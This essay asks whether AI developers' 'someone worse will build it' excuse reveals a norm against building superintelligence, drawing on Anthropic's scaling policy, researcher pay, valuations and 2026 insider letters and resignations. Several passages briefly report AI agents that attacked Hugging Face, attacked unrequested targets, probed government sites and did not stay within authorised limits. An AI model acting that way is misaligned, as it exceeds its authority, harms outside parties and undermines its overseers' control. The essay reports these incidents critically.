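Words like "safe" reassure people about the product, but developers also have to explain why they are building something they call dangerous. A common explanation is that someone worse would build it otherwise. Like the American explanations for keeping land mines in South Korea, this may be a sign that developers recognise a norm against what they are doing.

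The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we do.
2. We would build it better than they would, because we are more careful or have better aims.
3. Our joining in does not make the outcome worse.
4. So we may build it.

Altman was using the first two premises before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he told Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk was more explicit about why Google would be worse. He wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that it would be "really bad news" if Google's DeepMind won, The Decoder reported.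 According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, Brockman and Sutskever recalled Musk's concern that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

Anthropic makes the argument about careless developers in general. Its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models called the company's strategy a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. The constitution also said that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously. A month later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warned that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

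In the version of the argument about governments, China replaces the careless company. Rendall and colleagues describe a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to compete fiercely. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and thought a healthy lead would leave time to get safety right. They also quote Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Aschenbrenner was justifying something he considered dangerous, whereas Trump's slogan gives no reason beyond winning itself and doesn't suggest that the race needs an excuse.

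### Why an excuse can be evidence of a rule

When Nicaragua sued the United States for arming rebels and mining its harbours, the International Court of Justice (1986) had to decide whether custom forbids the use of force even though states often use it. The court held in paragraph 186 of its judgment that a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance. If a state appears to break a recognised rule but claims an exception that the rule itself allows, its defence confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies. The United States claimed such an exception when it said it was helping to defend El Salvador.

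Kratochwil and Ruggie (1986), in *International Organization*, made a related argument about international regimes, the shared rules and expectations that govern areas such as trade. Because regimes depend on shared understandings, researchers assessing them have to interpret how a state explains a violation and how other states respond, as well as count violations. A government that restricts imports and pleads an emergency, for example, is disputing only how a trade rule applies.

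The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza found something similar in individuals. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), they noted that many juvenile delinquents felt guilty, admired honest people and thought it wrong to rob certain victims. They took this as evidence that delinquents accepted society's rules, and proposed that they used justifications to suspend them. Delinquents might deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, say the victim deserved it, attack the people condemning them, or appeal to loyalty to their friends. "Someone worse will" resembles denying injury, because the harm would supposedly happen anyway. It can also appeal to loyalty, when the speaker claims to act for humanity or his country.

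In all these cases there was independent evidence of the rule. The UN Charter already restricted the use of force, trading partners had signed treaties, and the delinquents knew that theft was illegal. No recognised rule forbids building superintelligence, so a developer's excuse cannot confirm one in the way the court described. The excuse is weaker evidence that a rule may be emerging, and that rule may not be about superintelligence. The developer could be answering the much older objection that people should not endanger others without their consent.

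### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. His first example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if nobody did such work, but says someone else would take the job if he turned it down. Glover found such arguments puzzling because people use them to defend acts they otherwise admit are wrong. He took them seriously, since someone who judges acts only by their results has little to object to if the result really would be the same. But he thought people often overlook side effects, such as the influence of one person's choice on others.

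Two years earlier, Bernard Williams had described a case closer to that of superintelligence. A chemist, George, is offered a job in weapons research, and if he refuses, it will go to a man who would pursue the work with more zeal. A utilitarian would therefore tell George to accept. Williams thought this ignored George's special responsibility for what he does. If Williams is right, the conclusion can be false even if all three premises are true.

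Altman's 2015 email resembles the scientist's admission in that he had at least wondered about stopping AI altogether. But he was writing to Musk, who was well known for his alarm about AI and became one of OpenAI's main funders. He also did not say that developing AI was wrong, and people can want to stop something without blaming anyone for it.

### Danger without wrongdoing

The argument "if we don't build it, someone worse will" may be evidence of fear and competition but not of a norm against building superintelligence. Supermarket managers who open a branch because a rival would otherwise take the site are not admitting that it is wrong to open one. Even the word "worse" need not imply guilt. A surgeon who agrees to a difficult operation because the only other surgeon available is less skilled admits that the operation is dangerous, but she does not think surgery is wrong.

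One way to tell these possibilities apart is to ask whether the speaker would stop if rivals verifiably stopped. The supermarket would still build its shop, and would probably make it bigger. A developer who finds the work acceptable only because of the threat from a rival should stop once that threat is gone. A developer who only feared an accident might stop too, since there would no longer be any reason to hurry.

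This is why it also matters whether the speaker accepts the burden of proof. If he thinks the work is wrong unless he can justify it, he should justify it to other people, and wait when he cannot. A developer who thinks the work is merely risky can weigh the risk privately and continue while the evidence is unclear. Accepting the burden would not prove that he finds the work shameful, just as it does not prove that drug companies find theirs shameful.

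OpenAI's 2018 charter gave a partial answer to the first question. The company promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, and to help that project instead. The promise follows from the second premise, because the argument no longer applies if the rival would do just as well. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified.

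### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's policy answers both questions in much more detail, and those answers changed in February 2026. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this commitment always had an escape clause, though many people read it as an unconditional promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The policy's first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up recklessly. The second version also allowed this if any competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

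The February version dropped the general promise and kept two narrower ones. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

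So if every rival verifiably stopped, Anthropic would be in the lead and would have promised to stop too, at least until it could show that its model was safe. An ordinary competitor would not promise to use up its lead in this way. But the promise is easy to make if Anthropic does not expect to have to keep it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives his own views in a post from the same day (Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative, but he does not want it to commit in advance to pausing. He believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by one company as an opportunity.

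Karnofsky's explanation also differs from the company's. In its policy, Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", in which all would be safer if all held back. Karnofsky, the policy's main architect, writes that he does not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, asking whether Anthropic would stop if others did means asking about a situation he hardly expects.

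In April 2026 Anthropic added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and the July version kept the sentence. This makes a pause easier to imagine but does not commit Anthropic to anything, and the company described the April update as mostly clarification.

Anthropic's answer on the burden of proof is mixed. Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strong protections and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker protections and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. Both of its promises to delay require clear or strong evidence about what rivals are doing, so the default under uncertainty is now to continue. But Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why the benefits of its models justify the risks.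 It also recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Anthropic accepts the burden as a rule for the whole industry but will not carry all of it alone. Amodei's September 2026 call for the industry to coordinate its pace is consistent with this position.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons for the change: the difficulty of telling whether a model had passed a danger threshold, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. An executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. These are good reasons to doubt that a pause by one company would work, but they do not suggest that anyone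 at Anthropic thought building the models was wrong.

There is some evidence of shame, but it concerns broken promises. Karnofsky complains that many people treat any loosening of the policy as "inherently dishonorable". He also says such policies were partly meant to make it embarrassing for a company to miss its own safety standard. In 2023, when he and the testing organisation METR were developing the idea, METR proposed that a company invoking the escape clause should tell its staff, its board and state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. That would have been very close to what the court described in the Nicaragua case, because the company would have upheld the rule by claiming an exception to it. Anthropic can now proceed without claiming an exception, though it still has to explain itself in a Risk Report.

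Anthropic's policy is therefore reasonable evidence of a norm against building very capable systems without adequate safeguards, at least when others observe that norm too. It is much weaker evidence of a norm against pursuing superintelligence itself, because Anthropic could meet all of these conditions and still build it.

### Does joining make the race worse?

Developers can most directly affect the third premise. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing leaves less time to work out how to control AI, diverts money from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety.

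A simple calculation shows how much this matters. *The numbers are invented.* Suppose a careless rival working alone has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and we would have a 10% chance. If we join, we are as likely as the rival to finish first, but the race adds *x* percentage points of risk whoever wins. The total risk is then

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 + *x* = 15 + *x* per cent.

Joining helps only if *x* is less than 5. If we have a one-in-five chance of finishing first, the total is 18 + *x*, so *x* must be less than 2. A small lab therefore needs to be more confident than a large one that it is not speeding anyone up.

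OpenAI's arrival provoked at least one rival. Transformer reports that Altman heard DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits to try to kill the new lab. The 2015 plan was to create one alternative to Google, but by 2024 people who had founded or worked at OpenAI had started three more competitors, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, and each company could cite the others as its reason for continuing.

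In an example from Glover, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next time, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, yet all the villagers still go hungry. Similarly, each laboratory might truthfully say that it had brought superintelligence forward by only a few weeks, even if together they had brought it forward by years.

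A company can also reduce the risk without finishing first. After Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund say that these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Such influence would lower the rival's 20% in the calculation. Nobody has measured whether the improvement outweighs the acceleration. A developer who took the third premise seriously would try to estimate both, just as a state claiming self-defence should be able to show that it was attacked.

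The government version of the argument has a further weakness. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep describing a race. Acting on the first premise could then make it true.

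## What do researchers' pay and company valuations reveal?

Executives choose how they justify building superintelligence, but they have less control over what it costs to staff and fund the work. If enough people thought the work shameful, companies would have to pay researchers extra, and investors would buy the shares only at a discount. Since 2024, researchers' pay and company valuations have both risen to record levels. The valuations are reasonable evidence that few investors object, but the pay is very weak evidence of what researchers think.

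### Meta's offers to researchers

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its superintelligence work. The size of Meta's offers to individual researchers is less certain. That month, Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. He was trying to keep those staff, and Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating.

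The New York Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, described a Meta offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch declined but joined Meta a few months later. Because both men eventually joined, their refusals look more like bargaining than disapproval.

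Company-wide totals are less dramatic. OpenAI's share awards to staff came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, but that figure does not separate researchers from other employees.

### What investors have paid

| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Basis for the valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
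| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Unnamed sources |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | Company |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | Company |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | $11–15 billion | $1.25 trillion | Unnamed sources |
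| Anthropic | November 2026 | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | Public share sale |

Safe Superintelligence is the most informative case because it had no product or revenue, so its investors were paying for Sutskever's team and its one goal. Its valuation still rose more than sixfold in seven months. Thinking Machines raised a similar amount without naming superintelligence as its goal, so companies evidently didn't need the word to attract money, though using it doesn't seem to have put investors off.

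OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, 47% more than in March, although its agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. The valuation was also slightly above the $1.2 trillion that investors were offering, as Dina (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. But the round fell short of the company's hopes. NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI had hoped to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. Two investors put the original target at $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

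NDTV attributes the cooler mood to a fall in AI shares, worries about infrastructure spending, and possible new obstacles to building data centres after the midterm elections. Voters' anger may therefore have made investors worry about delays, without making any of them ashamed to own the shares.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 each on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78, in the largest public offering on record. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The sale price valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion including shares that staff may receive later. A private round in May had valued it at $965 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

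Amodei said on the day Anthropic went public that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Investors who bought the shares must have thought such delays would be affordable or unlikely.

### Why a large salary is ambiguous

A salary combines the ordinary rate for a job, a premium for scarce skill, and any premium for doing work that people think wrong, but outsiders see only the total. In 1776, Adam Smith attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of opera singers to both their rare talent and the discredit of using it to earn a living. He predicted that their pay would fall if the public stopped looking down on them, because more people would apply. Leading opera singers are now respected and still well paid, so rare talent may account for more of their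 pay than Smith thought.

Suppose a company offers a researcher $10 million a year to work on superintelligence. *The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars.*

| | No stigma | Strong stigma | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Premium for scarce skill | 9 | 3 | 11 |
| Premium for work thought wrong | 0 | 6 | −2 |
| **Offer** | **10** | **10** | **10** |
| Offer needed for an equally demanding job with an uncontroversial goal | 10 | 4 | 12 |

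The same offer fits all three cases. In the last one, the researcher would accept $2 million less to work on superintelligence, as Dasdan's claim about prestige would suggest. Only the bottom row distinguishes the cases, and it requires comparison with a second job that is identical except for its goal.

Scarce skill could easily explain Meta's offers without any stigma. Anthropic has $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. A researcher who made all that spending 1% more productive would be worth about $700 million in one year. Meta reportedly offered Deitke much less than that over four years.

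### How much extra does immoral work pay?

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, first tested whether Swiss workers earn more in industries seen as immoral. They asked 177 students to rate how immoral various industries were, and compared the ratings with the hourly pay of about 33,000 workers. After they controlled for age, experience, location and other differences, an industry one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 14.8% more. The researchers had chosen these industries themselves, including some, such as weapons and tobacco, that they expected people to disapprove of. They therefore repeated the test with industries chosen by assistants who did not know its purpose. The premium was then 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using those of a broadly representative sample.

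These industries could still pay more for some other reason, so Schneider and colleagues also created a labour market in a laboratory. They divided 240 participants into groups of six, who competed for jobs over 15 rounds. In some groups the job was to give a client harmless advice. In the others, it was to recommend an option that would cost the client money and reduce a donation for children's malaria treatment, while claiming that it was the best choice. The harmful job paid about 2.6 Swiss francs more per round, nearly twice the wage for the harmless one, and the gap grew over time.

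Before the job rounds, each participant in the experiment played a game in which lying earned them money and hurt others. The 27.5% who lied for gain later asked for the harmful job about 91% of the time, compared with about 62% for the rest. Of those who hadn't lied for gain, 21.5% never asked for the harmful job, though they could have requested up to 50 francs. Hardly anyone refused the harmless job.

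In a second experiment, on jobs connected with gun violence, refusing the job did no good because someone else always filled it, while a worker who accepted could pay to reduce the harm slightly. The more honest participants still tended to avoid the job, so they seem to have disliked taking part in it regardless of the consequences. Stigma might therefore drive away the people who would do the work most carefully. In this experiment, though, workers in the harmful job paid to reduce the harm more often than workers in a comparable beneficial job paid to do extra good.

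If the Swiss figures are a rough guide, any extra pay to compensate for disapproval would be far too small to notice in Meta's offers. An extra 15% on a $10 million salary is $1.5 million, and two companies could easily differ by more than that in what they think the same researcher's talent is worth.

Disapproval might not raise pay. Suppose 5,000 people are qualified to build superintelligence, and companies need only 1,000. If 1,000 don't mind the work, companies can hire them without paying a premium, even if the other 4,000 are disgusted by it. The economist Jeffrey Carpenter and his co-authors found a similar effect in an experiment on risky jobs. Riskier employers had to pay more, but the difference shrank once workers could move and those who minded risk least took the risky jobs. So we can't infer from a small premium that researchers approve of superintelligence, or from a large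 salary that they disapprove.

### Do investors shun "sin stocks"?

A stigma among investors should lower a company's share price. When some investors refuse to hold the shares, the others have to own more of them and take on more risk, so they pay less. They can then expect a higher return, which makes raising money more expensive for the company.

Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, looked for this effect in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions such as pension funds and banks held about 23% of these companies' shares, compared with 28% for similar companies. Fewer analysts covered them, and their valuations relative to measures such as the accounting value of their assets were 15–20% lower. From 1965 to 2006, their shares outperformed those of similar companies by 0.26–0.29 percentage points a month, or more than 3% a year.

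*Sin Stocks Revisited* (Blitz and Fabozzi, 2017) argues that sin stocks' extra return has nothing to do with shame. Shares in profitable companies that invest cautiously tend to do well in any industry, and many sin companies fit that description. Once Blitz and Fabozzi allowed for both traits, the extra return was statistically indistinguishable from zero in the United States and slightly negative in Europe. An earlier study by Richey, described in Swedroe's *Sin Stocks Are Profitable*, had reached much the same result, with the annual advantage falling from at least 2.5% to 0.1%.

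Han, Li and Onishchenko (2021), however, found in *Shunned Stocks and Market States* that sin stocks kept outperforming from 2009 to 2018, even after accounting for seven influences on returns. They studied only the original three industries, whereas Blitz and Fabozzi added weapons and gave larger companies more weight, which may partly explain why their results differ. Hong and Kacperczyk's finding about who owns the shares is better evidence of a stigma because it doesn't depend on any explanation of the returns.

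The ownership figures also make the AI companies' list of backers weaker evidence against a stigma. Hong and Kacperczyk found that mutual funds did not avoid sin stocks, and they expected individuals to buy them willingly because others can't easily see what individuals own. NDTV names the fund manager T. Rowe Price among OpenAI's investors. Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). It raised another $26 billion from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, which supply chips or computing power and so have a commercial interest in its growth. Whether pension funds, universities and churches invest would be a better test, because they have to answer to people who might object.

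Even a real stigma may not show up in company valuations. Hong and Kacperczyk cite a study that found the shareholder boycott of apartheid South Africa had little visible effect on companies that operated there, because they did so little of their business in the country. *Is sin always a sin?* finds that public attitudes affect institutions' holdings of sin stocks less when the institutions expect a company to do well. Investors expect AI companies to do extremely well, so some may be buying shares in companies whose work they dislike.

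### What Anthropic warned its shareholders about

Public companies must disclose risks to investors, and stigma can be one of them. Schneider and colleagues note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International have both told shareholders that their image makes it hard to recruit. A similar warning from an AI company would be unusually good evidence of a stigma, because a company has no obvious reason to invent such a problem.

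The length of a prospectus's risk section is a poor guide to how disreputable a company is. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's risk section and 15,600 in Meta's, but also 50,400 in Quantinuum's, though Quantinuum makes quantum computers and faces little hostility. Lawyers also have good reason to include too many risks, since a shareholder may later sue over one they left out.

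The filing warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that a serious accident with anyone's frontier AI could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry", which resembles Miller's prediction that disgust would spread by association, except that an accident has to happen first. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a similar warning that Anthropic's brand could suffer if it failed to manage safety risks. Both warnings are about harm or carelessness, and neither treats building powerful AI as discreditable in itself. Boston 25 News lists the possible loss of key staff among the "mundane" risks, and a bank might list the same one.

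In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan, and says the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic told investors that failing to build self-improving AI was a business risk. A company that expected investors to be ashamed of this goal would probably have described it less directly. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound like a normal company, which could mean it expected investors to be afraid.

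In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, management professor David Hsu pointed out that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors still bought the shares and paid more than the company had first asked.

### Judging investors and workers separately

High valuations are better evidence about stigma among investors than high salaries are about stigma among workers. Stigma lowers share prices, so high valuations mean that any stigma is weak or that the expected profits outweigh it. But stigma and a shortage of skilled workers both raise salaries, so high salaries are compatible with any amount of stigma.

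The valuations make it very unlikely that investors as a group refuse to fund superintelligence, but they can't rule out a milder stigma like the one on tobacco. The 15–20% discount that Hong and Kacperczyk found would be hard to detect in AI shares, because there is no similar company without the stigma to compare them with. Ordinary financial reasons can also produce a gap of that size, as they did when OpenAI's valuation came out about 17% below the highest reported target. Exclusion lists would be better evidence, particularly if pension funds or universities banned AI companies and gave the pursuit of superintelligence as their reason. No major fund is known to have done so. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can also check whether such institutions hold fewer of them than of other large technology companies' shares, leaving out index funds because they buy whatever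 is in the index.

The most useful figure about workers would be the share of qualified people who refuse to work on superintelligence at any salary, along with their reasons. No laboratory publishes this. Researchers could estimate it by presenting AI engineers with hypothetical jobs that have the same employer, tasks and colleagues, some aimed at superintelligence and some at medical software, and asking what salary they would need for each. If the engineers wanted much more pay to work on superintelligence, that would suggest a stigma, provided they disapproved of the goal and weren't simply afraid of it.

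## Do people inside the companies see the goal as wrong or only as dangerous?

No one has yet asked AI engineers about those hypothetical jobs, so the best evidence of what insiders think is what they say in public and what they give up. There was plenty of both in 2026, and nearly all of it was about danger.

### A letter about pace

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. It said the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked Washington to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to prepare for a slowdown but did not yet ask for one, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

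The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Sutskever. According to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 533 of the first signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

The signatories were hardly defying their employers. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter from their official accounts. Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. The letter is therefore good evidence that people at these companies are worried, but not that they disapprove of what the companies are trying to build.

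Seventy signatories added public comments, most about speed, weak oversight or the lack of coordination. Several were lukewarm even about pacing. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly designed slowdown could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Teddy Lee of Anthropic wrote only that seat belts and speed limits save lives, which implies that development should continue with safeguards.

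Swante Scholz of Google came closer to guilt, worrying that his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. But only one of the 70, Anthropic operations manager Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, clearly criticised the goal. She wrote that the industry explicitly aims to build things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and called this "an insane and suicidal thing to do", especially without international governance. Even her objection is mainly about danger, and "especially" suggests that she would object less under proper governance.

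One in 70 may well be too low for insiders in general. These people were explaining why they had signed a letter about pace, and nearly all of them gave their names and employers. Anyone who thought the goal was wrong might have refused to sign, or never joined the industry.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for an actual slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Under Amodei's plan, each leading company would first give outside evaluators the same access as an employee so that they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.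 Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling later ones, so he thought the extra time would have been wasted. He now believes that one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. His argument is about when a delay is useful, and someone who thought the work was wrong would have had no reason to wait for better models before supporting a slowdown.

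Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). None of the five questioned whether companies should be building such systems.

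### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee. Six weeks later he resigned and said he was leaving the industry, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He accused both of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

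Coxon objected partly to who was making the decision. In his thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* published in Turkish, he called entering this race an arrogant gamble that nobody should launch from a private company's internal chat. A belief like this could turn fear into stigma, because it implies that the builders have no right to impose the danger. But he would apparently accept the work under other conditions. He told the Wall Street Journal that no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what would happen as the pressure grew.

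Three of Anthropic's safety researchers supported Coxon in public and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" and that Samuel Marks also endorsed it. Hubinger and Coxon describe the danger in nearly the same terms, but only Coxon concluded that he should stop. Hubinger fears the work without thinking it wrong to take part.

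Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press "to sound sensible" and express their fear in private, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. They are open about the goal, but if he is right, they conceal how alarmed they are.

Earlier resignations were mostly about other things. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 because he thought safety had taken second place to "shiny products", and then joined Anthropic. Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025 because, according to The American Bazaar, the company had become reluctant to publish research critical of AI. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that the world was "in peril". Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found the letter painfully short of specifics.

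Coxon's post drew over 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to an audience already angry about data centres and to the tendency of repeated claims to seem more plausible. The view counts are therefore evidence of the public mood in September 2026, but very little evidence of opinion inside the laboratories.

### What each of them objects to

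| Person or group | Date | Main objection | Objects to the goal itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | May 2024 | Lack of safeguards | No |
| Cunningham | September 2025 | Reluctance to publish critical research | No |
| Sharma | February 2026 | Not specific | Unclear |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | July 2026 | Pace, and the lack of tools to control it | No |
| Edwards-Appell | July 2026 | Building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them | Yes, as suicidal |
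| Pachocki | September 2026 | Pace, while alignment is unsolved | No |
| Coxon | September 2026 | The race, and private companies deciding alone | Under present conditions |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | No plan for aligning superintelligence | No |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis | September 2026 | Pace | No |
| Amodei | September and November 2026 | Pace, and authoritarian rivals | No |

One of the ten entries is an outright objection to the goal, and Coxon's is a conditional one. Neither is a claim that the goal would be wrong no matter what safeguards were in place. Sorting the entries took some judgement, particularly for Coxon's. A stricter reader would move his to "no" because he asked researchers to demand different conditions rather than give up the goal.

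### Restraint that cost something

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in the second half of 2026, after their agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until 28 August. In late September it said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal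 safety tests* (2026) that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

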